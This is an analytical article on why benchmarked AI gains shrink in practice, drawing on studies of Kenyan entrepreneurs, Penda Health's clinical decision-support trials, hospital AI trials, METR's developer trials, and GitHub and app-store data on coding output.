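A benchmark counts an answer as right if it names the best action, even if the person can't take it. Suppose seeing a specialist would do a patient 100 units of good, but the patient has only a 30% chance of getting an appointment in time. A pharmacist's treatment would do 60 units of good, and the patient has an 80% chance of getting it. On average, recommending the specialist would do 30 units of good and recommending the pharmacist would do 48. An AI that recommends the specialist would score higher on the benchmark, but the patient would be better off being sent to the pharmacist. The AI could recommend both, or ask what the patient can afford and how far they can travel.

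Business advice depends heavily on the person who carries it out. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 business assistant and measured everyone's revenues and profits. Later versions of the paper may count the participants differently, as the HBS AI Institute at Harvard mentions "over 300" entrepreneurs.

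In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues could not rule out that the assistant had no effect on average. But they report that entrepreneurs who had been doing well did just over 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect in the profits of small businesses.

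The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The researchers attribute the difference to which advice people chose and how they carried it out. The same suggestion can help one business and hurt another. In an invented example, a baker sells 100 loaves a day at 50 shillings each, and each costs 40 shillings to make, so the daily profit is 1,000 shillings. The AI suggests a 10% price cut. Sales rise by 30%, but the baker now earns 5 shillings a loaf, and the profit falls to 650 shillings. A more efficient baker, who makes each loaf for 25 shillings, cuts the price by 10% and also sells 30% more. That baker's profit rises from 2,500 shillings to 2,600.

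The Kenyan result therefore mixes a failure to choose well with a failure to carry out the choice. It also comes from splitting the participants into groups, and such results often fail to replicate. Still, it shows a risk that the formula for the realized gain leaves out. The formula sets the value of advice people don't carry out at zero, but a business owner who borrows money for an advertising campaign and gives up halfway is worse off than one who never asked for advice.

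Newer models might reduce the harm by asking about costs and cash reserves before suggesting anything. This experiment used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it can't show whether newer models do this.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists can also get more good advice than they have the time or equipment to use. Codreanu and colleagues report that AI saved scientists nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. This average includes only scientists who reported saving time, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

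Some of the time saved goes to checking the AI's work. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If seven hours is the saving before checks, a scientist who spends a quarter of it checking keeps about five hours.

The larger limit comes later, when ideas have to be tested. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These are self-reports, and a backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses staff or funding. But one would expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up generating ideas more than testing them.

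Suppose a laboratory can run 10 experiments a year and used to have 12 ideas worth testing. With AI, it has 24. It still runs 10 experiments, so if its scientists pick ideas at random and one in ten works, they make one discovery a year on average, as before. The extra ideas help only if the scientists, or the AI, can identify the best ones. If the 10 they pick from the longer list each have a 15% chance of working, they make 1.5 discoveries a year on average. For this laboratory, an AI that ranks ideas well would be worth more than one that produces more of them. Software teams have a similar problem when code changes wait for someone to review them.

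Scientists also seem to use chatbots mainly for work that doesn't involve experiments. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This help may still be important, since 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI, and all three researchers work for OpenAI.

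The loss is much smaller where scientists can check an idea on a computer. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, and Hall notes that AI has already solved several open problems in mathematics. But a biologist who gets a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and test it in living cells. Automated laboratories could close part of this gap, but James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, told Hall that they can run only a limited range of experiments so far, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be very expensive.

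## Did patients benefit when clinics used AI advice?

The trial by Goh and colleagues and most of its successors scored doctors on written cases. These scores are process measures, which describe how people do the work, such as whether a diagnosis is correct. Outcome measures describe the results of the work, such as a patient's recovery. Advice can improve process measures without improving outcomes, and few researchers have checked whether outcomes improve. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a review that found only 19 prospective randomized trials with real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine.

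Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Researchers there have measured the quality of clinicians' work and how their patients fared.

### An AI that checks the notes

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe alone after three years of training and another year under supervision. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

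Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe Penda's tool, AI Consult. The clinician types notes into the electronic record as usual. Whenever they finish a key field (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications) and move on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider:

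- Green means no concerns. A check mark appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a threat to the patient's safety. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can still leave the decision as it is.

NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

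Penda introduced an earlier version in February 2024. It worked only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically on every visit.

Much of the design work went into timing. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable reversing it. Penda also chose GPT-4o over reasoning models, which do better on hard health questions but take longer to answer. Managers who sat in on visits during the first month still found that answers arrived too slowly because so many clinicians were using the system at once. Engineers rebuilt the software, and the average response time fell below three seconds.

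The alerts also had to be rare enough for clinicians to take them seriously. Early versions showed red whenever a patient's history was incomplete, which happened very often in a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed that rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

### Why switching the tool on was not enough

On January 30, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", in which it checked the notes and stored the results but showed no alerts. This let Penda compare how often each group left a serious problem uncorrected. Its main indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was red at its last check.

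After a month, the AI was running on every visit but had barely changed what clinicians did. Those who saw the alerts had only a slightly lower rate than those who never saw them. Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so the problem was that clinicians relied on them too little.

Penda then began to manage the rollout more actively. A respected colleague in each clinic coached the others. Managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many clinicians. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them afterward, when the patient might already have collected the wrong medicine.

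The left-in-red rate then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits that triggered any red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Part of this improvement may instead reflect how clinicians wrote their notes. A clinician whose manager ranks them on red alerts has a reason to write notes that satisfy the software, which does not always mean treating the patient better.

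### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the AI with clinicians who didn't, from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study covered 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. It reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

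The table shows how much less often the doctors found errors in the AI group. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Fewer errors per 100 visits | Implied error rate without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 8.8 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 | 55% |

The error rates without the AI were very high. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that these rates may have inflated the results, as may the study's unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors. For example, raters could fault a clinician whose notes left out a relevant second diagnosis, such as anemia in a patient who came in with a cough. A clinic with fewer such errors would have less to gain from the AI.

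The raters also saw only the notes. If an alert prompts a clinician to record an examination they would have done anyway, the notes improve without any change in care. That could be one reason the largest relative reduction was in history-taking, though the AI may also have prompted clinicians to ask more questions.

Patients reported similar results with and without the AI. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The gap could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. But all the clinicians with the AI who answered a survey said that it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so there was good reason to want a more independent test.

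### The randomized trial: better notes, uncertain benefit

That test began days later. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

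The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which patients had been in the AI group phoned everyone on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family doctors then decided which events counted as failures.

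Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0%), but NPR reports a 23% decrease in failures with the AI from the same data. The 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician.

An invented example shows how the overall result can point in the opposite direction from the results within each clinic. Clinic A has many sick patients, and treatment there fails for 4% of patients without the AI and 3% with it. At clinic B, the figures are 1% and 0.75%. The AI group has 800 patients at A and 400 at B, so it has 24 + 3 = 27 failures, or 2.25%. The control group has 400 patients at A and 800 at B, so it has 16 + 8 = 24 failures, or 2.0%. The AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter in both clinics, but the AI group's overall rate is higher because more of its patients are at clinic A.

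Something like this may have happened at Penda, because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and would be more convincing if the raw figures matched it.

The family doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes, and chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so, as in the first study, the higher ratings may not reflect better care.

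Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in prescribing, which is harder to improve just by writing more. Clinicians made the correct antibiotic decision for fever in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it. Those with the AI were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. These comparisons were small, some with fewer than 150 patients in each group, so the trial could easily have missed modest improvements.

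Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The doctors thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. In at least 521 of the 716 cases they considered unjustified, the clinician had followed the advice partly or not at all.

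### Why the benefit is unproven rather than disproved

The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error from 13 fewer to one more. If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one trial in eight, which is too often to conclude that the AI helped. But most of the range lies on the side of benefit, so the trial can't rule out a benefit either.

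The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, and the results make a benefit of that size unlikely. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, because so few patients had a bad result to prevent. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial at the global health nonprofit PATH, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

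Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. Someone with a cold usually recovers even if the clinician misdiagnoses it. About 98% of the patients had no treatment failure even without the AI, so perfect advice could have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Clinicians made far more errors than that, but most evidently caused no harm measurable within two weeks.

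The AI's benefit to patients therefore depends on how often the errors it prevents would have caused harm. Suppose it prevents 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, as in the first study. If one in 11 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the AI prevents five failures per 1,000 visits, which is the trial's best estimate. If only one in 50 would have, it prevents about one, and a trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting the difference. Neither study measured what fraction of the prevented errors would have led to treatment failure.

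There are some reasons to expect that the true benefit is larger than the trial could show:

- Fourteen days is a short time. The boy with the heart defect would probably have recovered from his cold and counted as a success, even if nobody had found the defect.
- Clinicians in the control group had worked with the earlier version of the tool, and some had probably used the new one during the first study. They may have kept good habits that they learned from it.
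- Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so a clinic with weaker care might gain more.

Some results also cast doubt on the benefit. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, and prescribing didn't clearly improve. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first study also found a gap of five per 1,000 (0.5 percentage points) in patients who were not feeling better. Two results in the same direction are slightly better evidence than one, though both come from the same clinics and many of the same clinicians.

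The case for using the tool anyway is that it's cheap. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. These figures don't include the cost of building and maintaining the software or coaching the clinicians, and the coaching seems to have mattered a great deal at Penda.

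### What clinicians did with harmful suggestions

A cheap tool with an uncertain benefit is worth using only if it seldom does harm. The best evidence on harm concerns the earlier version, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked to ask for it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for advice. They judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it suggested an unsuitable medication or omitted a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the potentially harmful advice in 58% of these visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. The researchers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

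Sivanathan and colleagues argue that language models are not ready to assess patients without a clinician, and they cite these figures as a warning. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but they say this high average hid the dangerous exceptions, which clinicians did not reliably catch.

Clinicians were much less likely to act on good advice. In 547 visits, the notes they wrote before asking the AI contained a safety risk, and the AI's advice led them to reduce or remove it in only 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

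The gap between 58% and 22% may exaggerate how much more easily AI advice leads clinicians into errors than out of them. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved the AI failing to object to something the clinician had already written. Clinicians can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually requires changing the notes, and they made no changes in 62% of visits. Inertia therefore probably explains at least some of the 58%. In absolute terms, the advice reduced a risk in 118 visits, and possibly harmful advice ended up in the notes in 67.

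These visits had no comparison group, and the clinicians chose when to ask for help. The researchers also note that many of the major concerns were judgment calls, and that one of the 30 reviewers raised 10 of the 37.

### Advice that is wrong, or no better than a search

Sometimes the advice itself is not good enough to help patients much, even if clinicians use it well. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model the National Health Service records of 277 patients in the north-west of England. They asked it to find problems with the patients' medications and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then checked its answers.

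The result depends on what counts as a right answer. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who didn't. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right response for only 46.9% of patients. A test that scored only whether the model flagged the right patients would have missed most of these failures.

The model misjudged the context six times as often as it got medical facts wrong. It applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, was too confident when the records were unclear, and was wrong about how the health service works in practice. The study may overstate some of these failings, because the records contained only coded entries, without the written notes or the personal knowledge a family doctor might have. It also deliberately included many complicated patients. No clinician used the advice to treat anyone,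 so the study measures the quality of the advice and not its realized value.

Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it in the ALLIANCE trial, published as a preprint in August 2026. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic disease. A random half used Prof. Valmed, and the others used their normal resources.

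Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that two groups of doctors first answered without help. One group then used the software, and the share of its leading diagnoses that were right rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. The other group continued without the software and improved from 23.3% to 35.0%. The difference in final accuracy was well within chance. Doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case on average, and the others took 206.

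The software on its own was also right 33.3% of the time, so the doctors had no accuracy to gain from it. Both the benchmarked gain over a doctor with a search engine and the realized gain were about zero. The doctors still saved nearly two minutes per case without losing accuracy, which is a benefit if the time saving carries over to a clinic. It may not, because finding the answer to a written case is a small part of an appointment. In the Penda trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI.

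The time saved might also have a downside. After using the software, doctors rated their confidence at 57% on average, far above their accuracy. Knitza and colleagues saw signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the reverse of the pattern with Penda's red alerts. Doctors who used their normal resources were overconfident too, so the software didn't create their overconfidence. The trial's three cases can't show how the software would do on more common diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

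### Trials in which patients did better

Several trials of AI in hospitals have found better outcomes. The largest recent one, described in BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026), involved 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. It tested a system that analyzes brain scans and recommends treatment to the doctor. Over 12 months, patients at hospitals with the system had 27% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and related deaths.

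Another success is CONCERN, an early-warning system that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is getting worse. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it relies mainly on how often and when nurses check on each patient, rather than on blood pressure or temperature. Nurses tend to look in more often when something worries them, and the system makes that worry visible to the rest of the team. In a randomized trial with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is a 42% reduction, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. It is a lot to expect from a risk score, and a second trial might well find a smaller reduction.

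*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read patients' heart traces and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Significantly fewer patients died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings.

These systems and their trials differ from Penda's in ways that probably explain much of the difference in results. The patients were in the hospital, where a missed problem can kill someone within days and staff are there to act. Each AI does a single job, whereas AI Consult comments on anything from a rash to malaria. The trials were also larger. If the two groups in the CONCERN trial were about equal in size, there were roughly 450 deaths, compared with 196 treatment failures at Penda.

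None of the three systems is a general language model that gives advice on any subject. They show that software can improve patients' health by changing what clinicians do, but they are only indirect evidence that chatbots can.

Some reported successes are also weaker than they look. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 American hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with a system that alerts emergency teams. That is a 24% fall in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for how sick the patients were. The study did not use random assignment, so other improvements in care could explain some or all of the remaining difference. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026), a review of randomized trials, describes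 the clinical impact of such systems in intensive care as uncertain.

The table sorts the main results into process and outcome measures. A dash means that none of the results above is of that kind.

| Study | Process measures | Outcome measures |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, first Penda study | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients not feeling better, against 4.3%; could be chance |
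| Agweyu and colleagues, Penda trial | Better-rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans; no clear change in prescribing | Odds of treatment failure 23% lower after adjustment; could be chance |
| Agweyu and colleagues, review of 2024 visits | Advice reduced a risk in 118 visits; clinicians adopted harmful advice in 67 | No resulting harm to patients, but no comparison group |
| Normand and colleagues, medication reviews | Advice entirely right for 46.9% of patients | — |
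| ALLIANCE trial, from MedPage Today | Same accuracy in less than half the time | — |
| Chinese stroke trial, from BMJ Group | — | 27% fewer new vascular events in 12 months |
| CONCERN trial, from NEJM Journal Watch | — | Deaths in the hospital 0.55%, against 0.95% |
| *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* | — | Significantly fewer deaths within 90 days |

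## Why does faster coding not bring as much more finished software?

Penda's clinicians wrote better notes with AI, but their patients did not clearly get healthier. Software developers face a similar problem, and their code has to pass through more stages before anyone benefits from it. Developers' tools record most of these stages, so researchers can see where the gain from AI shrinks.

### From a line of code to a program in use

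Suppose a budgeting app counts some expenses twice. To fix this, a developer changes a few lines in one or more files and saves the changes together as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to have colleagues review the change before it joins the main program. They may ask for corrections. Once they approve the change, someone merges it. A repository holds the project's code and history. Eventually the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people must install to get the fix.

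Counts of commits, pull requests and releases are process measures. How much people use the software is closer to an outcome measure, although people also use software that does them little good.

Writing code is only 25% to 35% of the work of producing software, according to the blogger Dubach. If it takes 30% of the time and AI doubles its speed, the whole job takes 15% less time. If AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 70% as long as before, so a team could finish about 43% more jobs. These figures assume that AI doesn't affect the other stages, but it could speed them up or slow them down.

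### Two trials with experienced developers

From February to June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced contributors to open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach).

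METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers had better tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the first trial and now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

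An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks could affect a trial's result. A developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 120 hours by hand and 80 with AI, a saving of 33%. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

The argument depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. In the first trial they were wrong about the average effect, so their reluctance to work without AI does not prove a large gain. But developers can misjudge the average and still know which tasks suit AI best, which is enough to bias the result downward. Time saved can also overstate value, because a task that takes 2 hours with AI might never have been done if it took 20.

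METR mentions other problems. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from joining. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. Counting the time they spent waiting for an agent would make AI look slower than it was, and leaving all of it out could make AI look faster.

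METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Even a precise estimate would cover only the time spent on a task, not what happens to the code afterward.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Coding benchmarks usually leave out code review. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The AI proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem.

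In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they judged it as they would in their normal work.

Maintainers can be strict and inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

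Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than the model before it, and more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

METR leaves open the possibility that the models could write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. But someone has to write those instructions and comments, so a patch that needs two more rounds of review saves less time than you would expect from its test score.

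The slowdown in its 2025 trial surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The rejected patches make the slowdown a little easier to understand, but the maintainers came from only three projects, and the quality of AI code also depends on which AI wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in real projects, reports that on several measures code quality and later upkeep differed more between agents than between agents and people.

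### Where the gain shrinks

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, through nearly the whole path. They studied three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request.

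The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because some current developers who appear not to have adopted one may use AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks after they started.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
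|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | — | about 30% |

The gain in releases is about a sixth of the gain in commits. Economists call this share the pass-through, the part of a gain at one stage that reaches the final output. The dash is there because autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the 30% excludes any help they gave with releases.

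AI tends to write wordy code, which inflates line counts, so commits are a better starting point. The gain in commits still needs some care, because it is an average of each person's percentage change, and people who had coded little gained the most. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter made 62% more.

Developers may also adopt new tools just before busy periods. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be Docker's real effect, but it suggests that busy periods could explain up to 23 points of the gain from AI. Most of the 109% gain for supervised agents would remain.

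The release figure is the least certain. It covers only the roughly 12% of agent adopters who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so it misses anyone who published their first program with AI's help. Adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex published almost no more. Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers, so the difference may not be due to the tools.

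A count of releases can also understate progress. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish 12 a year however much AI helps, but each version may contain more.

### More apps, but no more use

To see whether new software finds users, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and measured how much people used them in their first three months, through ratings in Apple's store and downloads in Google's stores.

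About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Google Play had been shrinking for years, but its new apps rose from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose. Yet total use of new apps did not rise in any of these stores. In the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% over 2025.

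Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not benefit users much, either as hits or as niche products. The flat usage totals are good evidence against new hits. The rising share of ignored apps is weaker evidence against useful niche products, because it can rise even while more apps attract users. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings. Some of those apps could suit their users better than what they had before, without adding to total use.

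The researchers cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have not found them yet. Three months is a short time to build an audience, and people have limited time for apps. The app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, even though such software can be very useful to a few dozen people.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a weak-link model. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with effort at that stage, such as review or testing. If more of one can't easily make up for less of the other, writing much more code produces little more finished software when review effort stays the same.

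Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, one replaces the other easily. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.25 from the autocomplete results, which is close to the shoes. If the code that reaches a stage grows by a factor *A* and the effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output grows by this factor:

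```
growth in output = [ w·A^ρ + (1 − w) ]^(1/ρ),   where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Here *w* is the weight of the incoming code, roughly the percentage by which output rises when the code increases by 1%. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3.

In an invented version with one stage and equal weights (*w* = 0.5), ten times as much code multiplies output by (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of about 26%. The code's term is by then close to zero, so adding even more code barely raises output. The limit is 0.5^(−1/3), which is also about 1.26.

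The equal weights are only illustrative. Demirer and colleagues' best fit to the data is *w* = 0.75, and their path has five stages after coding. The table applies the formula to each version.

| Code grows by a factor of | One stage, equal weights | One stage, *w* = 0.75 | Five stages in a row, *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 43% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 59% | 9% |
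| No limit | 26% | 59% | 9% |

With the fitted values, faster writing alone could raise releases by at most about 9%. Autocomplete helps only with writing, and its adopters published 10% more releases, which fits the model well. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice the limit. If the model is right, they must also help at later stages, for example by summarizing a change for its reviewer. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gains in files, commits and pull requests, which were also larger than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

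The limit applies only while effort at the later stages stays fixed, and developers who write code faster have time to spare. In the version with equal weights, if code grows tenfold and review effort grows by half, output rises by about 89%, compared with 26% when review effort stays fixed. A manager who uses the time saved on coding for review and testing would gain far more than one who uses it to produce more code.

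Demirer and colleagues don't claim to have measured the true production process, and they fitted two numbers to only five results. Other explanations, such as a lack of good ideas for new projects, also predict shrinking gains. The model is most useful as a reason to look at the review stage, which other researchers have measured directly.

### What happened to review inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that use software from the firm Jellyfish to track their engineers' work. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests.

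Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved "issues", tasks that a team marks as done once the code is running for its users. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out one of more than 12%. At most about half of the gain in pull requests therefore reached finished work. Counting issues avoids the problem with monthly releases, because a release with more work in it resolves more issues. The researchers also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that teams had taken on bigger issues instead.

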